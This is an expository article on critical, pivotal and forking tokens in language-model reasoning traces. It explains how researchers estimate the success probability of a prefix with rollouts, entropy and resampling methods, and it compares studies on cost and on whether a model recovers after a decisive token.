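# Critical Tokens and High-Entropy Tokens in Language-Model Reasoning

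## What does it mean for one token to decide an answer?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A model trained to reason writes out its working on a problem before it states an answer. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of tokens. Most of them look routine, such as a connective, a digit copied from the line above, or the second half of a word already begun. Since 2024, several research groups have reported that a few tokens affect the answer far more than the rest. Papers call these critical, pivotal or forking tokens, and their definitions differ. In the broadest sense, a token is critical if choosing a different one at the same place would have made a correct answer much more or much less likely.

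In an example from *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a model working on a word problem wrote "owed", and no continuation from that point reached the correct answer. When the model had to pick another word at the same position, such as "paid", correct answers became much more common. Calling "owed" decisive is therefore a claim about texts the model might have written but did not, and stating that claim exactly requires some probability theory.

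### Sampling a trace

At each position the model reads the question and everything written so far, and computes a number $z_j$ for every token $j$ in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

The program draws the next token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the model produces a stop token. The quantity $T$ is the temperature. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at $T = 1$, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at $T = 2$. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, while lowering it favours the most likely token. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the program always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding.

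At any ordinary temperature, the same model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. It therefore makes sense to ask how likely the model is to succeed, both before it starts answering and after every token.

### The success probability of a prefix

A prefix is the question plus the tokens written up to some point. Its success probability is the chance that the model reaches the correct answer if it continues from there. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft language model, writes this as $p(\text{success} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i)$ and measures each token's effect by how much adding it changes this probability.

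Suppose a model is asked what a coat cost before a 25 percent discount reduced its price to 60 dollars. The correct method divides 60 by 0.75 and gives 80. Adding 25 percent to 60 gives 75, which is wrong. Suppose also that the model has a 0.60 probability of answering correctly before it writes anything, and that it then begins "So we add 25".

| Token | Success probability after it | Change |
|---|---|---|
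| So | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| we | 0.61 | +0.01 |
| add | 0.20 | −0.41 |
| 25 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Here "add" is the critical token. The model may still correct the mistake later, but most continuations now end at 75.

Researchers cannot read a success probability directly off the model, so they estimate it by sampling complete continuations, called rollouts, from the same prefix and calculating the share that end correctly. This is unusually easy with language. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) note in *VinePPO* that a text can be restarted from any intermediate point by feeding the partial text back to the model, whereas most reinforcement learning environments can restart only from the beginning. But a precise estimate takes many rollouts. Lin and colleagues drew 64 for each token, which leaves a standard error of about 0.06 when the true value is near one half. That is small enough to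 detect the fall at "add" but far too large to detect the rise at "we".

The phi-4 team plotted GPT-4o's probability of solving a competition mathematics problem after each token, using 529 rollouts per token. The probability started at 0.31, rose sharply when the model wrote "negative", and fell again at a later token, "(a". Such shifts can occur without a logical error. In another of the team's examples, the model does better if it cross-multiplies an equation at once than if it multiplies both sides by each denominator in turn, although both methods are valid. Success probability therefore depends on the model and its temperature, and a stronger model might succeed reliably with either method.

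### Token entropy

Rollouts show what happened after a token. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was just before it drew one. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, define the token entropy at position $t$ as

$$H_t = -\sum_{j} p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the model hesitates evenly between two tokens, the entropy is $-2 \times 0.5 \log 0.5$, or 0.69 nats. If it gives one token 99 percent and another 1 percent, the entropy is 0.056 nats. Despite its name, token entropy belongs to the distribution at a position and not to the token drawn there. Should the one-in-a-hundred token come up, the entropy at that position is still 0.056.

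Wang and colleagues collected over a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B generated on competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats, which is slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two words (about 0.693 nats). Papers on the subject usually call this top fifth the high-entropy tokens.

Entropy takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes the token probabilities, while estimating success probabilities takes dozens of rollouts at every position. Entropy would therefore be a convenient substitute. The two are mathematically linked, because the success probability before a token is the average of the success probabilities after each possible token, weighted by how likely each token is. In the coat example, suppose that after "So we" the model writes "add" with probability 0.41 and "divide" with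 probability 0.59, and that "divide" leads to success 90 percent of the time. Then $0.41 \times 0.20 + 0.59 \times 0.90$ gives the 0.61 in the table, and the entropy at that position is 0.68 nats. If the model had been 99 percent sure of "add", the success probability would already have been close to 0.20 before it wrote the word, and writing it would have barely changed that probability.

So a token the model was nearly certain to write cannot be critical in this sense. But an uncertain position doesn't always contain a critical token. An even choice between "So" and "Thus" has an entropy of 0.69 nats and probably doesn't affect the calculated price of the coat. A critical token can also occur at a position that isn't very uncertain. In the phi-4 team's example, GPT-4o drew "(a" with a probability of 0.12, against 0.88 for "(b". The entropy from those two probabilities is about 0.37 nats,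 much lower than for the even choice, but drawing "(a" cut the success probability by at least 0.2.

### Scoring the answer, the steps or the tokens

Training needs some judgement of what the model wrote. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, distinguish outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final result, from process supervision, also called step-level supervision, which gives feedback on each step of the working. They trained a reward model on 800,000 human labels that marked individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, so that it could predict such marks for new solutions. A token-level reward model scores each token instead. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, train one on pairs of better and worse answers, so no one has to label tokens by hand. Outcome supervision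 still takes the least work when a program can check the answer, but as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it doesn't show which step caused the success or failure.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a form of automatic outcome supervision. A program compares the model's answer with the known one or runs the model's code against tests, and the model receives a reward of 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails.

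### How one reward becomes the same advantage for every token

Turning that single reward into a change in the model requires the notion of advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out, or is expected to turn out, than the model's average from the same point. The action here is the choice of a token. When the reward is 1 or 0, the expected reward from a prefix is exactly its success probability. If $V_t$ stands for the success probability after token $t$, the advantage of that token is

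$$A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

which is the last column of the table. *OPPO* (2026), a paper on assigning credit to tokens, treats this difference as the ideal token-level signal and notes that the differences along a trace add up to $R - V_0$, the final reward minus the success probability at the start. If the coat trace ends at 75, its tokens share a total of −0.60. The word "add" accounts for −0.41 of it.

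A policy gradient is an update that makes each sampled token more or less likely in proportion to its advantage:

$$\text{update} \propto \sum_t A_t \, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid \text{question}, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for the token $y_t$ given what came before. The difficulty is that nobody knows $A_t$. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network to estimate the value of each prefix. That network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which does without it. For each question GRPO samples a group of responses, 64 of them in the original experiments, and compares each response with the others:

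$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The subscript $i$ numbers the response, $G$ is the size of the group, and no subscript for the token remains. The objective that training then maximises is, in simplified form,

$$J = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \sum_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t})} \, A_i$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the group and the fraction compares the token's probability under the updated model with its probability when the model wrote it. A cap on the useful range of this fraction, known as clipping, keeps any one update small.

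This version of the average follows *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that many later experiments use as their baseline. GRPO averages within each response first and then across responses, which gives a token in a long response less weight, and it adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. DAPO removes the penalty, loosens the upper clipping limit, and discards any group in which all responses are right or all are wrong, since every advantage in such a group is zero. DAPO also describes its loss as "token-level", which refers to the averaging over tokens, although the advantage is still one number per response.

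Suppose the model answers the coat question ten times and gets six right. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so a correct response has an advantage of +0.82 and a wrong one has −1.22. (DAPO uses rewards of +1 and −1, which give the same advantages after normalisation.) Every token in the wrong response that began "So we add 25" receives −1.22, whatever it contributed, so such training amounts to uniform per-token supervision within each response. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that, with a reward on the output alone, GRPO can distinguish good responses from bad ones but cannot identify which tokens within a response were good.

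Kazemnejad and colleagues remark that methods which treat all tokens equally often perform well, despite the classical expectation that accurate credit matters most when rewards come late. This is partly because the errors average out over many groups. About 60% of responses that open with "So" are right, so the token's credits of +0.82 in right responses and −1.22 in wrong ones cancel. Responses that begin "So we add" are right only a fifth of the time, and their credits average about −0.82. Uniform credit therefore points in roughly the right direction in the long run, but it is noisy in each individual response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a paper on credit assignment, describes this noise as manageable for a single reasoning trace of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, but much less so for agents that act over many turns. This is a rough scaling argument, and it doesn't establish how much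 training on a single trace would improve with more precise credit.

Tokens with equal advantages can also change the model by different amounts. If a token already has a probability of 0.999, that probability can barely rise, and the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's output scores is close to zero.

### Training on pairs of answers

Several methods for critical tokens build on direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) designed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* to learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. Because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities,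 ordinary DPO raises the probability of every token in the preferred answer and lowers that of every token in the rejected one, giving all tokens the same weight.

The phi-4 team objected to this. If the GPT-4o solution containing "negative" and "(a" were used as a preferred answer, DPO would strongly reinforce "(a", an unlikely token that had put a promising solution at risk. How serious this objection is depends on whether a few tokens decide the outcome in ordinary traces as well as in chosen examples, and, if they do, whether training should treat them differently. Training could do so by updating only selected tokens or by giving each token its own score.

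## How can resampling find the token that decided an outcome?

Researchers need a rule that turns a series of estimates into a choice of decisive tokens in ordinary traces. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* notes that earlier work on automated process supervision used search and rollouts to create training data for reward models that judge reasoning steps. In November and December 2024, three groups proposed rules for selecting single tokens. A fourth rule, from June 2026, adds a statistical test. All four involve regenerating the text from many positions, but they can select different tokens from the same trace.

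Consider an invented trace of eight tokens that ends in a wrong answer. Position 0 is the question alone.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Token 2 lowers the success probability by 0.26 and token 3 restores it, as might happen when a model corrects an error. Token 6 then removes nearly all the remaining chance of a correct answer.

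### The first token with no way back

Lin and colleagues considered only traces that ended in a wrong answer. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Cut the trace off after its first token, after its second, and so on to the end.
2. Sample 64 rollouts from each prefix and calculate the share that reach the correct answer.
3. Select the first token whose share is 0, provided that the share stays below 5 percent after every later token.

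With 64 rollouts, "below 5 percent" allows at most three correct answers. In the invented trace, the rule selects token 7. Token 6 caused almost all of the fall in the success rate, but it doesn't qualify because about 3 in 64 continuations still succeeded after it. The rule therefore marks where failure becomes practically certain, which may be later than the token that caused most of the fall. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and proposes a different definition.

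A score of 0 also doesn't prove that the model can't recover. If the true success probability is 2 percent, the model will still fail all 64 rollouts more than a quarter of the time.

Almost every wrong trace has a critical token under this rule, because a model that has stated a wrong final answer seldom corrects it. Lin and colleagues found a critical token in 199 of 200 traces. We can't conclude from this count that failures happen suddenly, because a trace whose success probability fell from 0.60 to 0 in 300 tiny steps would also have a critical token.

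### Pivotal token search

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* looks for jumps instead of for zeros, and it counts jumps in both directions. The phi-4 team wanted to create training pairs from many questions, so it designed a search that doesn't have to measure every prefix. The search needs a complete response, an automatic check of the answer, and a threshold called $p_{\text{gap}}$. It works as follows:

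1. Take a segment of the response, beginning with the whole of it, and estimate the success probability before and after it.
2. If the two estimates differ by less than $p_{\text{gap}}$, stop searching that segment.
3. If they differ by $p_{\text{gap}}$ or more and the segment has several tokens, split it in two and return to step 1 with each part.
4. If they differ by $p_{\text{gap}}$ or more and the segment is a single token, record that token as pivotal.

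The search splits the sequence at the midpoint of its cumulative log-probabilities, so each part contains about the same total surprise. A long run of near-certain tokens adds almost nothing to that total, so the search makes few cuts inside it. This loses little information, since near-certain tokens can't be critical.

In the GPT-4o example from the same report, the threshold is 0.2. The token "negative" raises the success probability from 0.42 to 0.93, and "(a" later lowers it from 0.95 to 0.71. With the same threshold, and supposing that all eight tokens of the invented trace were equally surprising, the search runs like this:

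| Segment | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–8 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Split |
| Tokens 1–4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Stop |
| Tokens 5–8 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Split |
| Tokens 5–6 | 0.60 | 0.05 | Split |
| Token 5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | Not pivotal |
| Token 6 | 0.58 | 0.05 | Pivotal |
| Tokens 7–8 | 0.05 | 0.00 | Stop |

If the program stores its estimates, it needs rollouts from only five prefixes instead of nine. But it never searches within tokens 1–4, where a fall of 0.26 and a rise of 0.27 nearly cancel out. The phi-4 team acknowledges that the search is sure to find every pivotal token only if the success probability moves in nearly one direction throughout the response. The team also states that the search finds only pivotal tokens. That holds for exact probabilities, but with a finite number of rollouts, a noisy estimate can cross the threshold and make the search report a token that isn't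 pivotal.

The search saves more on longer responses. If one large jump accounts for nearly all the change in success probability over a 1,000-token response, about ten halvings isolate it, so the search measures roughly a dozen prefixes. The team saved further effort by using only questions with an initial success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare on questions that are very easy or very hard for the model.

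### Forcing the alternatives

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, asked whether another plausible token at the same position would have led to a different answer. They studied GPT-3.5 in four steps:

1. Generate one response by greedy decoding, called the base path, and record the most likely tokens at each position.
2. At each position, force every token that had a probability of at least 5 percent, up to ten of them, and sample 30 continuations from each.
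3. Have a second model extract the final answer from every continuation.
4. Combine the answers into one distribution per position, giving each forced token a weight equal to its probability.

If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after forcing token $w$ at position $t$, the combined distribution is

$$o_t = \sum_w p_t(w)\, o_{t,w}$$

In the coat problem, the model writes "add" with probability 0.41 and "divide" with probability 0.59. Suppose that after "add", 80 percent of continuations end at 75 and 20 percent at 80, while after "divide", 10 percent end at 75 and 90 percent at 80. The overall probability is then 0.39 for 75 and 0.61 for 80.

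The method doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it works on stories too. It also counts as important any tokens that change the answer without changing the chance of success. For example, Bigelow and colleagues count a fork when one token leads to the wrong answer 75 and its alternative to the wrong answer 45.

They look for forks in two ways. One uses a change-point model, which fits straight lines to a series and allows abrupt breaks between them. To get a single series, they calculate how far each $o_t$ lies from the distribution at the start of the response. They conclude that a break exists if, under the model, at least one break is more than nine times as probable as none. Thirty samples leave a lot of noise at any one position, but a shift that lasts for many positions is still detectable. In the invented trace, the collapse at token 6 would probably qualify if the text continued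 long enough, but the dip at token 2 lasts for only one position and could be mistaken for noise.

Reducing each distribution to its distance from the starting one loses some information. If the starting distribution is evenly divided among three answers, certainty in the second and certainty in the third are equally far from it, so a switch from one to the other would not change the distance.

The other way is a survival analysis, which can detect forks that the base path passed without taking. At each position, the researchers compare the answers after every forced alternative with the answers after the token in the base path. They add up the probabilities of all alternatives for which the two distributions differ by more than a threshold. This total is the hazard $h_t$, the probability that sampling would have sent the response somewhere quite different at that point. Under the standard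 definition, the probability of passing all positions up to $t$ without such a switch is

$$S_t = \prod_{t' \le t} (1 - h_{t'})$$

The paper's printed survival formula is 1 minus the product of the hazards, which doesn't match its description of survival falling as hazards accumulate. With a hazard of 1 percent at each of 100 positions, survival falls to 0.37. The main results use a distance threshold of 0.6. For a question with two possible answers, that means moving about 0.42 of the probability from one answer to the other.

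In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer was Robin Tunney, but the base path began the name with "Mia" and ended with Mia Sara. When the researchers forced "Robin" at the same position, the distribution of answers changed completely.

### A threshold that allows for noise

A fixed threshold treats every estimated fall of 0.2 alike, although estimates near one half vary more than those near 0 or 1. Ko and colleagues therefore adjust the threshold to the expected noise. They sample one response per problem, keep it whether it is right or wrong, and run $N = 64$ rollouts from each position. They call a token a cliff token if

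$$\hat p_{t-1} - \hat p_t > 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{N} + \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{N}}$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the estimated success probability after token $t$. The square root is the standard error of the difference between the two estimates. A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard errors in a given direction 5 percent of the time. So if a token's true effect were a fall of exactly 0.1, noise would push it over the threshold about once in twenty attempts.

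For an estimated fall from 0.60 to 0.35, the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.2400 + 0.2275)/64}$, or 0.0855, and the threshold is $0.1 + 1.645 \times 0.0855 = 0.241$, so the fall of 0.25 passes. For a fall from 0.60 to 0.40, the standard error is 0.0866 and the threshold is 0.242, so the fall of 0.20 doesn't pass, though a fixed threshold just under 0.2 would count it. A fall from 0.20 to 0 is the same size but passes because its threshold is 0.182. In the invented trace, tokens 2 and 6 are cliffs, but token 3 is not because it is a rise and this test counts only falls.

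The test misses many real effects of moderate size. If a token lowers the true success probability from 0.60 to 0.35, the test would detect it in a fresh set of rollouts only slightly more than half the time.

False alarms also matter because the test runs at every position. If the true success probability stayed at exactly 0.5, noise alone would produce about 3 false cliffs per 1,000 tokens with the adaptive threshold, compared with about 14 with a fixed threshold of 0.2. Even with the adaptive threshold, a 300-token passage at that probability would contain about one false cliff on average. False cliffs are very rare where the model is almost certain to succeed or fail.

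Ko and colleagues partly checked the original estimates by drawing new rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff in each wrong trace. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems, the average fall in the new samples was 0.37. For Qwen3-8B, the averages on three benchmarks were between 0.11 and 0.15, below the estimated fall of about 0.18 that a token needs to count as a cliff. These Qwen3-8B averages came from only 16 traces. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers select tokens for their large estimated falls, and here it suggests that the original estimates exaggerated the effect of some Qwen3-8B cliffs.

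The base threshold also strongly affects how many cliff tokens are found. The study's threshold of 0.1 yields 709 in 1,610 traces, while 0.2 yields 202 and 0.4 yields 80. The researchers rejected 0.2 because in preliminary work it missed many tokens that clearly triggered failures. Any statement about how common critical tokens are should include the threshold used.

| Source | What the researchers estimate | Which token they select | Which responses qualify | Selection in the invented trace |
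|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Success probability after every token | The first with a score of 0, if all later scores are below 5% | Wrong ones | Token 7 |
| *Phi-4 Technical Report* | Success probability at the ends of segments | Any that raises or lowers it by at least $p_{\text{gap}}$ | Those with a checkable answer | Token 6 |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Distribution of answers after each plausible token | Any where the distribution shifts abruptly, or where an alternative leads to different answers | All, including stories | Probably token 6 |
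| Ko and colleagues | Success probability after every token | Any that lowers it by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors | Those with a checkable answer | Tokens 2 and 6 |

### What the rollouts cost

Measuring every position is expensive because each rollout has to write the rest of the response. If a response has $T$ tokens, a rollout from position $t$ generates about $T - t$ more. With $N$ rollouts at every position, the total is

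$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} N(T-t) \approx \frac{NT^2}{2}$$

Resampling a 1,000-token trace with 64 rollouts at each token takes about 32 million generated tokens. A trace ten times as long takes a hundred times as many, or about 3.2 billion.

Lin and colleagues report an average of 581,425 extra tokens per response on GSM8K, another set of grade-school word problems, and 7,613,942 on the competition problems of MATH. According to the formula, responses of only about 135 and 490 tokens would produce these totals. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens per response even with 30 samples per alternative. Each response cost roughly two dollars to analyze, so they used only about 30 questions per task.

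Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours for their 1,610 traces, an average of 2.5 per trace. The average rises steeply with trace length, from about 0.6 GPU-hours on GSM1K to 7.5 on the AIME 2025 competition problems. They had already reduced the work by stopping once the success probability had stayed at 0 for 20 consecutive tokens, and by capping rollouts at between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. Their largest models have 8 billion parameters. None of these studies includes a comparable measurement at every token for a large model writing tens of thousands of tokens.

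Halving the standard error requires four times as many rollouts. When the outcome's probability is near one half, a drop of 0.05 would reach 1.645 standard errors only with about 540 rollouts on each side of the token.

### Checking fewer positions

Running rollouts from only every fourth or every thirty-second token, and looking for a large fall between neighbouring checkpoints, reduces computation but misses most cliff tokens. Ko and colleagues tested this on traces they had already measured in full. Checking every 4 tokens recovered 40.7 percent of the cliff tokens, and checking every 32 recovered 34.5 percent. About 40 percent of the flagged stretches contained no cliff token, because several small falls can add up to a large one.

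They attribute the missed cliffs to recoveries within the same stretch. Pivotal token search has the same weakness, because it compares only the two ends of a segment before deciding whether to look inside. But sampling noise would produce the same pattern. If the 64 rollouts from one position happen to fail unusually often, the estimate falls there and recovers at the next position, even when the true success probability hasn't changed. Wider spacing would hide both real recoveries and these false ones.

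### Borrowing samples from neighbouring positions

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 method, provides evidence that sampling noise matters. For two multiple-choice questions, it generated 1,000 continuations from each alternative at every position. With that many samples, the distribution of answers became smooth except for a few sharp changes. Disagreement between separate batches of samples shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of samples, as expected from pure sampling noise. Much of the movement from token to token in a small sample is therefore noise. The cliff study used mathematics problems, so this result doesn't show how many of its 709 cliffs are false.

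If neighbouring positions usually have almost the same distribution, estimating each one separately wastes samples. Bigelow and colleagues combine them in three steps:

1. A change-point algorithm divides the response into segments at the places where the answers appear to shift.
2. Within each segment, a weighted average pools the answers from nearby positions, with the closest counting most. The averaging stops at the segment's boundaries so that it doesn't blur a fork.
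3. Cross-validation, which tests each setting on samples held back from the fit, chooses how readily the algorithm inserts a boundary and how widely it averages.

They tested the method on 100 questions, using 200 samples per alternative as the reference. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measurements at every fourth token, smoothing 30 samples was about as accurate as taking 100 without smoothing. Smoothing helped more when they measured every token, with 30 smoothed samples about as accurate as 220 unsmoothed ones. With 100 samples at every fourth token, smoothing no longer helped.

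These are averages over whole responses, and the outcome distribution is flat through most of a response, but finding critical tokens requires accuracy at the forks. With 30 samples, the error near forks was 0.067 at a spacing of 4 tokens, 0.094 at 8 and 0.159 at 16, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions). At wider spacings the error levelled off because the method had effectively missed the fork.

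Smoothing helped around forks where the distribution shifted by at least 0.10 from one position to the next. It gave no clear benefit with a minimum shift of 0.15, and was marginally worse than the raw data with a minimum of 0.20. The largest forks are most like critical tokens, so the method is mainly useful for reducing false movement in the rest of the trace. Its error ranges are also too narrow. On the questions used for development, its 90 percent intervals contained the true value only 48 to 64 percent of the time. According to the paper, an autonomous language-model agent called Silico produced the research and the first draft under human direction.

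### Using other signals to choose candidates

Paraphrase probing avoids rollouts when it looks for candidates. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, start from the observation that a model sometimes solves a reworded problem after failing on the original. Their method has five steps:

1. Have the model reword the question in several ways while preserving its numbers and logical structure.
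2. Generate a reasoning trace for the original question by greedy decoding.
3. Attach this same trace to each reworded question and compute the model's next-token probabilities at every position.
4. Mark each position where the most likely token is no longer the one in the trace.
5. At each marked position, subtract the probability of the token in the trace from that of the new favourite, and select the position with the largest difference.

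Under greedy decoding, every token in the trace is the model's first choice given the original wording, so if a different token ranks first after the question is reworded, the rewording must be the cause. Suppose a reworded question gives "winning" a probability of 0.70 at a position where the trace has "subtracting", which now has a probability of 0.10. The score is the difference, 0.60. Because the trace already exists, the model can process all its positions in one pass per reworded question.

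Shi and colleagues checked the candidates on 100 wrong GSM8K traces from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a looser form of the rule from Lin and colleagues that requires a score below about 5 percent at the token and below about 10 percent afterwards. The candidates met these conditions more often than random tokens did, and replacing them improved accuracy more. Random tokens are a weak comparison, though, because most of them are routine. A score near zero also shows only that the trace had failed by that point, and an earlier token may have caused the failure. Shi and colleagues don't report how many of the tokens found by exhaustive rollouts the probe would also find.

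For large training sets, Lin and colleagues replaced rollouts with contrastive estimation, which compares the probabilities from two specially trained models. By their count, contrastive estimation on GSM8K needs 0.002 percent of the forward passes that rollouts require, although this count treats a pass over a whole response as equal to a pass that generates one token.

Entropy takes even less compute, but it also picks out choices that affect only the wording, such as "So" or "Thus". To exclude these, *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) substitutes tokens in a greedy response and compares the outcomes of several rollouts, so that words with the same effect aren't counted as critical.

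## How much of success or failure rests on a few tokens?

If a token decided the outcome, replacing it should change how often the model succeeds. Lin and colleagues tested this on 200 wrong traces, half from GSM8K and half from MATH. They blocked the critical token in each trace, so the model had to generate a different one. About 30 percent of single attempts then reached the correct answer (pass@1). With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved more than 90 percent of the problems at least once (pass@64).

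When the critical token stayed in place, both scores were zero because the selection rule only picks tokens with a score of zero. Pass@64 is also a lenient measure. A model that succeeds on only 4 percent of attempts has a 93 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64.

The 30 percent is more informative, but it doesn't measure how much the critical token lowered the success probability. Suppose the model writes the critical token with probability 2/3 and always fails afterwards, while the alternatives succeed 30 percent of the time. The success probability before the token is $\frac{2}{3} \times 0 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0.30 = 0.10$, so writing the token lowers it by 0.10. Blocking the token raises the probability from 0 to 0.30 only because the model can no longer make its most likely choice.

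Ko and colleagues applied the same selection rule to seven other models and restarted each wrong trace just before the critical token. On GSM1K and MATH500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH), each model's average success rate was between 0.05 and 0.15, so most of the chance of a correct answer was already gone before the critical token.

### Restarting before and after a cliff

The cliff rule selects tokens for the size of the fall, so the new rollouts that Ko and colleagues drew on either side of the first cliff measure it more fairly. These are the average success rates in wrong traces, with the number of traces in brackets:

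| Model | GSM1K, before → after | MATH500, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 → 0.28 (4) | 0.45 → 0.34 (9) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.38 → 0.36 (4) | 0.58 → 0.43 (9) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.63 → 0.38 (20) | 0.44 → 0.31 (21) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 → 0.23 (21) | 0.54 → 0.27 (27) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.59 → 0.32 (20) | 0.47 → 0.15 (21) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.52 → 0.20 (31) | 0.43 → 0.23 (22) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 → 0.49 (8) | 0.48 → 0.39 (14) |

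Another 11 wrong traces with cliffs came from AIME 2025. Across all 242 traces, the average success rate fell from about 0.52 before the first cliff to 0.28 after it. A single token thus removed a little under half of the chance of success. The model could still have reached the correct answer after that token, and the rest of the decline came later.

When Ko and colleagues restarted before the cliff, pass@64 was 1.0 in every setting. The selection rule nearly guarantees this, because a token counts as a cliff only if the estimated success probability before it is at least about 0.18. They also report that restarting before the first cliff beat restarting before the zero-score token in 18 of 19 comparable settings. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either token, since restarting earlier in a failed trace usually removes more of what went wrong. The difference between adjacent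 positions is better evidence of a single token's effect.

A smaller experiment covered 17 cliffs where Qwen3-8B had sampled a token other than its most likely one. Substituting the most likely token raised the success probability in 15 cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it slightly in one.

### Critical tokens and visible mistakes

A person checking a failed solution would normally look for the first false statement. Lin and colleagues compared their critical tokens with the error tokens that human annotators had marked. The two differed in 65 percent of the GSM8K traces and 87 percent of the MATH traces.

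| Type of error | GSM8K traces | Critical token differs | MATH traces | Critical token differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 60 | 34 | 54 | 43 |
| Missing step | 17 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| Misunderstood meaning | 22 | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Degenerate text, such as repetition | 1 | 1 | 21 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 65 | 100 | 87 |

(These counts come from the paper's data on token positions. Its printed GSM8K percentages for missing steps and misunderstandings appear to be swapped.)

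In GSM8K, the critical token came before the marked error in 33 traces and after it in 32. In MATH, it came before the error in 56 traces and after it in 31. The critical token can come first if a valid choice leads the model into a calculation that it nearly always gets wrong. The success probability then falls at the choice, and the wrong number that follows barely lowers it further. The critical token comes after the error when the model makes a mistake that it sometimes corrects. Some continuations still succeed, so the success probability reaches zero only at a later token.

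The critical tokens in GSM8K included 40 ordinary words and 15 punctuation marks, as well as 32 numbers and 13 operators. Some of the mismatch between critical tokens and marked errors may arise because the comparison counts a critical token as different even when it is right next to the marked error.

### Recovery after a bad token

A trace with a cliff can still end correctly. Ko and colleagues found at least one cliff in 358 of their 1,610 traces, and 116 of those 358 (32.4 percent) ended correctly. Nearly half of the 358 had more than one cliff.

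In one correct trace on an AIME 2025 problem, Qwen3-4B's probability of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token, and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither token was the arithmetic error, a miscalculated value of 443. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct its work, and the probability rose to 0.80.

Such a strong recovery can't be common. A prefix's success probability is the average over its possible continuations, so a prefix at 0.16 can lead to a prefix at 0.80 at most a fifth of the time. If it did so more often, the average would exceed 0.16.

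The same reasoning helps explain the 32.4 percent. Across all 358 traces, right and wrong, the new continuations succeeded about 56 percent of the time from just before the first cliff and 37 percent from just after it. At a 37 percent success rate, about 131 traces would be correct, which is fairly close to the actual 116. Most of these "recoveries" therefore don't need a special explanation, because the first cliff often left the model with a good chance of success, and some may involve no correction at all.

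Larger models recovered from cliffs more often. The share of traces that ended correctly despite a cliff rose from 27.6 percent for Qwen3-0.6B to 51.5 percent for Qwen3-8B, and from 23.2 percent for Llama-3.2-1B to 35.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Ko and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at correcting themselves. Shallower cliffs could also contribute in the Qwen3 family, since Qwen3-8B's drops were small when remeasured.

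### Failures without a cliff

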